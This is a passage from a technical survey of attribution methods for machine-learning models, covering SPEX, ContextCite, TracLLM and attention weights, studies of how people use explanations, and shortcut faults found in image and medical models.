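$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 1.5\,u_{\text{never}} + 0.5\,u_{\text{fails}} + 2.5\,u_{\text{never}}u_{\text{fails}}.$$

The last term is the largest, adding 2.5 when both words are present or both are missing and subtracting 2.5 when only one is present. For longer inputs, the formula can have a term for every set of words. Mathematicians call this a Fourier transform, and the numbers in front of the terms are its coefficients.

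Kang and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output $f$ for randomly masked inputs. If $\hat f$ is the explanation's prediction and $\bar f$ the average output, they calculate

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f - \hat f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}.$$

A perfect explanation gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0. In the example, the full formula gets 1, and the best formula without the joint term gets 0.29. Adding the Shapley scores to 1, the score when neither word is present, gets −0.43. The resulting predictions are exactly right when both words or neither are present, but 5 points too high when only one is.

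### How SPEX finds the combinations

A review of 1,000 words contains over eight trillion groups of five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and chooses which words to mask so that it can identify those groups from the model's outputs.

1. It draws eight random masking patterns, combines them in all 256 possible ways, and runs the model on each combination.
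2. From the 256 outputs it calculates 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients of a different random batch of word groups. If few groups matter, many of the totals contain only one large coefficient.
3. It repeats the runs with the mask reversed for a selection of words, hiding those that were visible and restoring those that were hidden. A group's coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of the group's words. In the example, reversing "never" flips the sign of the joint coefficient, and reversing both words leaves it alone.
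4. Each reversal therefore gives a yes-or-no clue about which words are in the group. SPEX chooses the selections with a BCH code, which engineers designed to correct errors in transmitted data. The clues can then identify any group of up to five words. For a pair of words, the code still works if up to three of the clues are wrong.
5. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the totals, which can expose others, and continues until it finds no more. To help with this, it sorts the groups into batches in three independent ways.

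Kang and colleagues give the number of model runs for $n$ features as roughly $C \cdot 2^b \cdot t\log_2 n$, with $C = 3$ ways of sorting, $b = 8$ patterns and $t = 5$ for the size of the groups. For 1,000 features this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97, or about 38,000. The exact count is 43,008, because the code comes only in certain lengths and needs 55 reversals in addition to the original masks. At one second per run, one explanation would take about twelve hours, though a user with enough computers could do the runs in parallel.

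The researchers tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and DROP, with Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers treated each sentence as a feature. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph, and for these they treated each word as a feature. The table gives the average $R^2$ for some of the shortest and longest inputs.

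| Data | Features per input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

LIME is a fairer comparison than SHAP, whose values are negative here, because Shapley's rule was never meant to predict the output for random masks. SPEX beats LIME by 0.09 to 0.17 in these rows. For the longest reviews, SPEX needed only 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words, but it left 29% of the variation unexplained. The test also hides about half the words at a time, which produces texts unlike real reviews, so an explanation could do well on them and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word from the real review. Kang and colleagues therefore also masked the features that each tool ranked highest,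 and on long inputs, masking SPEX's choices changed the output more than masking those of the single-feature tools.

Another test of SPEX used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX attributed them to those words in combination with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the well-known version of the puzzle. For Llama-3.2-3B, which was right 11.8% of the time, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%. SPEX thus identified a helpful change, but this is only one puzzle, and the model still got it wrong most of the time.

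### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, look for the same kind of combinations with about a tenth of the runs. They noticed that when a combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. When they dropped one feature from an important combination, the remaining features were also listed as an important combination over 80% of the time on average.

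Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one feature at a time along a path. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted trees to predict its outputs, and extracts the combinations from the trees with an exact formula. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear formula in tests with DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, and CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

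Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ runs for $n$ features, or 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. Their inputs had at most 512 features, but for 1,000 the same rule would give 20,000 to 80,000 runs, no clear saving over SPEX. They also confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when a combination matters but its parts don't, in which case the reported combinations may misrepresent the language model. Even when the combinations are correct, few people will want to read 200 of them, and both teams say that better ways of displaying them are needed.

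### Tracing an answer to its sources

Many users of language models only want to know which passage in the documents they supplied led the model to a particular statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between a passage that supports a statement and one that caused it. A sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it, and a person checking the answer needs to find that sentence.

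ContextCite is LIME with sentences as the features, the probability of the original answer as the output, and equal weight for every altered copy. Since only a few sentences usually matter, the method sets most coefficients to zero and needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Two of the sentences produced the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well. But in Kang and colleagues' HotpotQA results, linear formulas explained only about half of the variation in the output when an answer needed facts from several sentences.

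*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers "Alice is taller than Charlie" after reading that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence supports the answer alone. Suppose the answer's probability is 1 with both sentences and 0 otherwise. Each sentence then contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second, so its Shapley score, the average over both orders, is 0.5. TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%, which raises each sentence's score to 1 and makes important passages easier to spot. However, the scores no longer add up to the output, so they show that a passage mattered in some combination but not how large its share was.

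TracLLM also saves runs by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it can begin with ten groups of 20, keep the five highest-scoring groups, split each in half and score them again. It reaches single passages after five or six rounds. If a passage that supports the answer shares a group with one that counts against it, the search may discard both.

Wang and colleagues want to use the tool after someone has planted false passages for a model to find. In one such attack on a set of search questions, it identified 89% of the planted passages. They also mention a Reddit joke that led Google's search assistant to recommend glue for keeping cheese on pizza. An engineer who has a wrong answer and 200 retrieved passages needs a short list of those that may have caused it, and can check each one by deleting it and asking the question again.

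*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens, so that a user can trace one name or date in an answer to its source. It replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour lookup, so the model doesn't have to be rerun. The lookup finds places in the document where the preceding words resemble the words before the token in the answer. Suppose the answer contains "2025", and the three most similar places in the document, from most to least similar, continue with "2025", "2024" and "2025". The lookup counts as correct if the nearest place available continues with "2025". Shapley's rule then gives the three places scores of 0.83, −0.17 and 0.33.

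These scores are exact for the lookup, but faithful to the language model only if it behaves like the lookup. A place can get a positive score only if it is followed by the answer token. If a model is given "five" and "seven" and answers "twelve", neither number can get a positive score.

Using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, TokenShapley found the passage that people had marked as right in 92.5% and 82.2% of cases on two data sets. A method that compares the model's internal activity found it in 83.9% and 70.8%. On questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley was barely ahead of ContextCite, scoring 0.417 against 0.412 on a combined measure of precision and recall. People mark the passages that support the answer, so these tests don't establish what caused it. Only one test removed the top sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. ContextCite with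 64 runs did better on it, with a fall of 1.38 against 1.01 for TokenShapley. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite optimises this measure directly, but this is also their only measure that depends on how the language model responds to a change.

### Attention weights

A transformer's attention weights set how much each position in the text draws on the others. They can be read as influence scores without extra computation, but researchers dispute whether they explain predictions. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they don't, because the weights in their text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradients, and very different weights could produce the same predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text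 while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Finding different weights that produce the same prediction also doesn't prove that the original weights fail to explain it.

The two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation has to do. Attention weights fail if an explanation has to be the only possible account of a prediction. If it has to reflect what the network computed, they give only part of the information, because the network multiplies each weight by a value from the position being attended to. Suppose a unit gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "awful" a weight of 0.1, while their values are 0.1 and −5. "The" contributes 0.09 and "awful" contributes −0.5, so the word with the smaller weight has the larger effect. After several layers, each position also carries information from other words, which makes the weights even harder to trace to the input.

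Researchers now mostly treat attention weights as one possible explanation, to be tested against the effects of actually changing the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare ContextCite with attention weights averaged over all layers, and call this simple baseline effective. But in the beer reviews with random labels, the weights mostly missed the only useful words, which is a reason to test them before trusting them.

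Layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers takes the values into account. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Reduan Achtibat and colleagues split the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, then pass both halves further back. The −0.5 from "awful" becomes −0.25 for the weight and −0.25 for the value. As in other networks, this takes one backward pass, whereas SPEX would need tens of thousands of runs. Achtibat and colleagues report better results than other tools in tests that remove tokens in order of their scores, including on Mixtral 8x7B, a model of about 47 billion parameters. The method still gives one score per token, so for "never fails to impress" it can show that "never" and "fails" both mattered, but not that they mattered as a pair.

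### When the model's answers are random

Shapley's rule requires that the same set of features always produce the same output. This is true when a tool calculates the probability of a fixed answer, but not when the model writes a new answer each time, as in the work of Naudot and colleagues.

With two features, the output for the first feature alone appears with a plus sign in the first feature's score and a minus sign in the second's. Normally the two cancel when the scores are added. If the output is 0.6 the first time and 0.8 the second, the total is off by half the difference, or 0.1. Naudot and colleagues work out which of Shapley's guarantees survive in four versions of the calculation.

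| Version | Completeness | Equal scores for interchangeable features | Zero for a feature that never changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's rule, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley's rule, one stored answer per set of features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley's rule within a sliding window of neighbouring features | No | No | Yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

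For the versions that draw new answers, the guarantees in the last two columns apply only if the measured outputs happen to be identical. A symptom that the model ignores will still get a non-zero score if the model words its answer differently on the second attempt. Naudot and colleagues don't claim that identical outputs are likely.

Storing and reusing the model's answers restores all three properties and reduces the number of model calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the scores then describe only one set of random answers, and the researchers warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each set of features makes the scores steadier but does not restore completeness. A user can repeat the whole calculation to see which scores stay roughly the same.

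In their experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. They compared the faster versions with Shapley's rule, so the results show how well those versions match it, but not whether Shapley's rule describes the model correctly.

### Tools that agree with each other but not with measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared influence scores with the effects of changes inside GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). As features, they used the components of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a small number of active components. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict from 116 of these components whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input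 to score each component's influence on the probe's predictions. To measure real effects, they strengthened each component inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

| Tool | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

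The three tools' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the effects. Of the correlations with the effects, only those of 0.28 were statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who took the tools' agreement as confirmation would have been overconfident about which components mattered, and would not have learned whether a component made the model more positive or more negative.

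The experiment's design makes it hard to attribute the whole mismatch to the tools, because they explained the probe while the effects came from GPT-2. The probe may rely on components that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested a linear probe, for which all three tools give the same exact scores, so calculation error could not have caused a mismatch. Those scores correlated with the effects at only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction.

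Averaging probably explains part of the scores' failure to predict the direction of the effect. The table uses each component's average score over 2,000 sentences, measured against the average of similar sentences, so positive and negative scores largely cancel. Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction better, but their correlation with it was only about 0.1.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a component that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only word that carried sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. LIME had a similar problem with photographs whose watermark was missing.

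### Larger models and long reasoning

Apart from Mixtral, the open models in these experiments mostly have between 66 million and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini may be larger, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, and the tests on them covered one puzzle and one list of symptoms. None of the studies reports results for a model released in 2026. SPEX and ContextCite aren't limited to small models by their methods, since both need only a model's outputs. Researchers would have to measure whether a few combinations still account for most of the output in a much larger model.

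Models that write out long reasoning before they answer require more computation to explain. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the 43,008 runs for a 1,000-word prompt would produce 430 million tokens. Reusing the original reasoning in every run would avoid this, but that reasoning often already contains the answer, so masking the prompt might change very little and every word would seem unimportant. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as features. The scores would then show how much the answer depends on each step, but would not answer the user's original question about the prompt.

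## Studies of people who use the explanations

Most of the tests so far compare scores with a model's behaviour and do not involve the people who read the scores. Researchers who study users measure at least four outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they can spot its errors, whether they make better decisions with its help, and how confident they feel. An explanation can improve one of these and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

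Recent studies have found mixed effects of explanations on people's trust in AI systems. A 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, covers 20 papers on explanations, with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when people saw heatmaps in complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations demanded more mental effort, slowed people down or left their trust unchanged. Even where explanations increase reliance, this helps people only when the system is right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, found that people who considered their AI systems explainable also tended to report understanding them. The paper acknowledges that such self-reports can't show whether people relied on the systems when they should have.

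### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a person has to accept or reject a network's predictions. Without heatmaps, she accepts 90% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. Heatmaps make her more trusting, so she accepts 95% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. The table shows how many of every 100 decisions she gets right.

| Network's accuracy | Correct decisions without heatmaps | Correct decisions with heatmaps |
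|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78 | 73 |
| 80% | 84 | 84 |
| 90% | 87 | 89.5 |

In every row of the table, the user catches fewer of the network's errors when she sees heatmaps, which researchers call over-reliance. The heatmaps still improve her decisions overall if the network is accurate enough. The result of an experiment can therefore depend on how many wrong predictions the experimenter includes. Researchers often include far more than a user would meet in practice, because they need enough errors to study.

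Predicting the network's output is a separate skill from doing the task itself. Someone who has learned that a network labels any animal on snow a wolf can predict its outputs without being able to tell a wolf from a husky.

### Predicting what a network will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well 1,150 people recruited online could predict a network's answers. Participants saw five images with the network's answers, and most of them also saw a heatmap for each image. They then had to predict the network's answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps so that a map couldn't give away the answer. They did this three times.

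Each participant worked with only one tool. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that the software made without using the network, which marked whatever catches the eye in a picture. The second group shows whether people do better simply because a map makes them pay more attention.

In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in their veins and edges but not clearly in shape. In the third, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help participants predict the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

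| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Eye-catching areas | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people discover that the first network used the background. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients clearly helped with the leaves. No tool helped with the foxes.

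Colin and colleagues looked for the reason the maps failed on foxes. Deletion tests did not predict which tools would help people, and some of the least helpful tools scored best on them. Map complexity, measured by how well the image file compressed, didn't explain the failure either. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A map can show that a network uses an animal's ears, but not whether it responds to their width or their pointed tips. That detail matters much more when both animals are foxes than when one background is snow and the other is grass.

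This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differ in other ways. The network's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 images, in which case no explanation of those images would have helped. The researchers also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for that is thin, because the maps of eye-catching areas lowered performance by three or four points on the animals and raised it by two on the leaves.

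### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, a tool that searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the network's score for the label
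- a map of the most prominent object, made by a separate program that ignores the network being explained
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label.

The label was wrong for two thirds of the photographs in the study. Half of these were adversarial images, altered slightly to fool the network. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
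|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heatmaps made little difference for everyday photographs, and Extremal Perturbation made people worse at judging dog breeds. The results for heatmaps looked better when the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match the mix in the original data, where most labels are right. On everyday photographs, a rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time.

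However, the map that ignored the network also helped, so the gain is poor evidence that people learned why the network chose a label. They may have looked at the object more carefully, or they may have become more suspicious, since people who saw this map tended to reject more labels.

For dog breeds, the automatic rule got 81.1% right under the same weighting. Only the group with similar images did better, at 82.9%. The others did worse, with or without heatmaps. Most people couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap that covers a dog's body doesn't show them how. On adversarial photographs of dogs, both heatmaps and similar images tended to make people accept wrong labels.

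The study also included 11 machine-learning researchers, who judged everyday photographs. The five shown Grad-CAM maps got 68% right and the six shown similar images got 77%, but these groups are too small to tell which helped more. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so the results don't cover those methods.

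### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People in that study could rely partly on their own knowledge of the objects. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names so that participants had to judge from the explanations. They recruited 950 people for 19 small studies of Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable.

In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map and said whether they thought the network's prediction was right. They believed 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71% of the time when the network was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

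The second result doesn't necessarily mean that the maps were unfaithful. When a network misidentifies a bird, its evidence for the wrong species outweighs its evidence for the right one, and faithful maps would show this. A person can catch the mistake only by recognising that the evidence is bad, which takes some knowledge of birds.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. Their design can't fully support this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. They left out such a group because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had nothing to base their answers on. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE asks people to rate vague concepts on a fine scale, and their answers can vary widely.

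The participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk use such as self-driving cars. Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5, after they saw how they had done, and several said they had expected to do better.

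### Clinicians and a biased model

A larger test with professionals, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The researchers asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

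According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases. The first two came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right without AI, and the table shows how much this changed with AI.

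| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heatmaps when they used the sound model and 2.2 points higher when they used the biased ones. The 2.2-point gain made up for only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased predictions. With those predictions, clinicians mainly became worse at ruling out diseases that patients didn't have.

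The heatmaps for the biased models accurately highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in older patients, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. But a patch of colour over the spine doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age, so the clinician has to work that out and then decide to discard the advice. This is the problem that Colin and colleagues found with foxes, but here the map is faithful and the reader is trained.

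The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than clinicians in general. Clinicians treating real patients may check a model's advice more carefully, or less carefully if they are busy. The biased models in the study also highlighted areas well away from the relevant part of the X-ray, which should have made their biases easier to notice than many real ones.

### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

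In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave each of 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using American census data from 1994. Five explored their model with SHAP. The other six had an additive model, whose curves show exactly how it uses each feature. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked questions that should have led the participants to them.

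| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |
| Accuracy needed improving, with only 20 wrong predictions as a guide | 8 of 11 |
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

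The age problem made the predictions jump at 38, which was visible in the charts. Education's importance was split between its two columns, so each looked less important than education as a whole.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, despite receiving standard tutorials. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious or seeing explanations that the researchers had altered to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

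These results show that people misread the charts, but not whether they would have done better without them. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that made this comparison with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Participants who had static charts from SHAP or an additive model spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those with no such tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

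The researchers attribute this to a habit of stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. One of their examples uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Changing a 37-year-old survivor's age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, because the passenger travelled first class. A chart showing that older passengers were less likely to survive makes a reversal seem likely, but it shows average effects, not how age interacts with class for one passenger.

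Participants who used interactive tools to explore such changes found the work harder and the tools less usable, and still settled for inaccurate answers. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical. That link comes from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't show that making people doubtful would make them more accurate. The main result combines users of SHAP with users of the additive model's exact curves, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of having a convenient chart.

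### Finding out why an explanation didn't help

If people do no better with an explanation than without one, the scores may be unfaithful, the display may be hard to read, or the task may be one where an explanation can't help. Researchers have to rule out two of these causes before they can attribute the result to the third.

To check whether unfaithful scores are the problem, an experimenter can plant a feature, as in the experiments with known right answers, and show people an explanation known to be correct. If they still do no better, unfaithful scores can't be the reason. The study with biased chest X-ray models came close to this design. To check whether the display is the problem, the experimenter can give the same information in another form. For example, if Jabbour and colleagues had also told some clinicians in words that the model was relying on age, they could have learned whether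 the heatmap was the obstacle.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to check whether the task leaves room for improvement. It measures how often people are right without explanations, then estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do by combining their answers with the information in the explanations. If people get 85% right alone and the ideal decision-maker would get 86%, even a perfect display would add little. People could still exceed the estimate, since an explanation might also prompt someone to reread the case and notice something new.

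The paper applied this method to two earlier studies in which people judged texts with the help of AI. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three explanations reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations helped little because, by the paper's calculation, they contained almost no information that people's own answers lacked. Most readers notice the word "awful" without a tool to highlight it, but they may not know which words are typical of a deceptive text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

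This fits several of the tasks on which explanations have helped. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, participants didn't know how to sort the leaves, and the maps showed them where to look. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which influence scores helped people detect fake reviews and predict from medical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They also cite a study of predicting house prices, in which the scores helped little and sometimes made people's predictions worse. In 2025, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that lay readers of radiology reports were more likely to agree with experts when the AI's suggestions came with explanations. The study measured the majority vote of several readers, so the benefit to a patient reading alone could be different.

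An explanation doesn't always help people who lack knowledge, though. The lay people who judged dog breeds needed to know how the breeds differ, and heatmaps didn't show them that.

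## Use in hospitals, banks and laboratories, and the law

Influence scores have helped researchers find serious faults in models that had passed the usual accuracy tests. In the clearest cases, the researchers treated the scores as a lead and then confirmed the fault by changing the input.

### Shortcuts found in real models

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image. Both recognised horses very accurately, but layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different maps for them. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner of the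 photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text there naming the source, and nobody had noticed that this tag was typical of horse pictures.

The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits were enough to prove the shortcut, but the researchers needed the map to know where to cut.

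The deep network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked one by one through its maps for all 20 classes of object. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups a model's similar maps together. For aeroplanes, one group highlighted the edges of the image. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the borders, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

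In another of the team's cases, a network played a pinball video game better than people do, but its maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few nudges.

The best-known medical example concerns networks that several teams reported in 2020 could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 others came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

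The problem first appeared when the networks were tested on X-rays from Spain and lost half of their predictive performance. Saliency maps then suggested a reason, since they often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. But some maps also highlighted the lungs, so the maps alone did not show how much the networks relied on signs of disease.

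DeGrave and colleagues used two further methods to find out. First, they trained a second kind of network to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like X-rays of infected ones, and vice versa. The network altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed side markers. They then swapped the markers between real X-rays. A marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

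DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanations before they use such models, but their results support a combination of tests. Testing a network at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in both sets of X-rays, which would help them wherever infection rates differ between men and women. The maps were useful partly because the researchers already had reason to suspect the data, and Adebayo and colleagues found that maps work best when the user suspects a visible shortcut.

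Some faults in these data would be hard to see in any map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses a separate network for each suspected shortcut and checks whether that network can tell positive X-rays from negative ones. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, and none of the influence tools that Adebayo and colleagues tested could reveal that a network relied on blur.

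### Eligibility criteria in cancer trials

Influence scores have also supported a conclusion about patients, though the evidence is more mixed. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that eight in ten patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer do not qualify for drug trials. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, looked for entry criteria that trials could relax. They used the health records of 61,094 patients to imitate completed trials, and calculated each trial's hazard ratio, which is the death rate with the new treatment divided by the rate with the comparison treatment. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment.

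They then used Shapley's rule to divide the change in the hazard ratio among the entry criteria. The features were these criteria, which a trial either applies or drops, and the model was the whole survival analysis. Many common criteria, including several based on laboratory tests, had little effect on the hazard ratio.

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise this study for treating Shapley values near zero as proof of no effect. Suppose a trial has two criteria, a kidney test and a limit on earlier treatments, with these results.

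| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Kidney test only | 0.85 |
| Treatment limit only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The kidney test raises the ratio by 0.05 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. But dropping the kidney test while keeping the treatment limit would raise the trial's hazard ratio from 0.70 to 0.75, making the treatment look less effective. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't strictly cover criteria that are either on or off, but the example shows that the inference can fail for them too.

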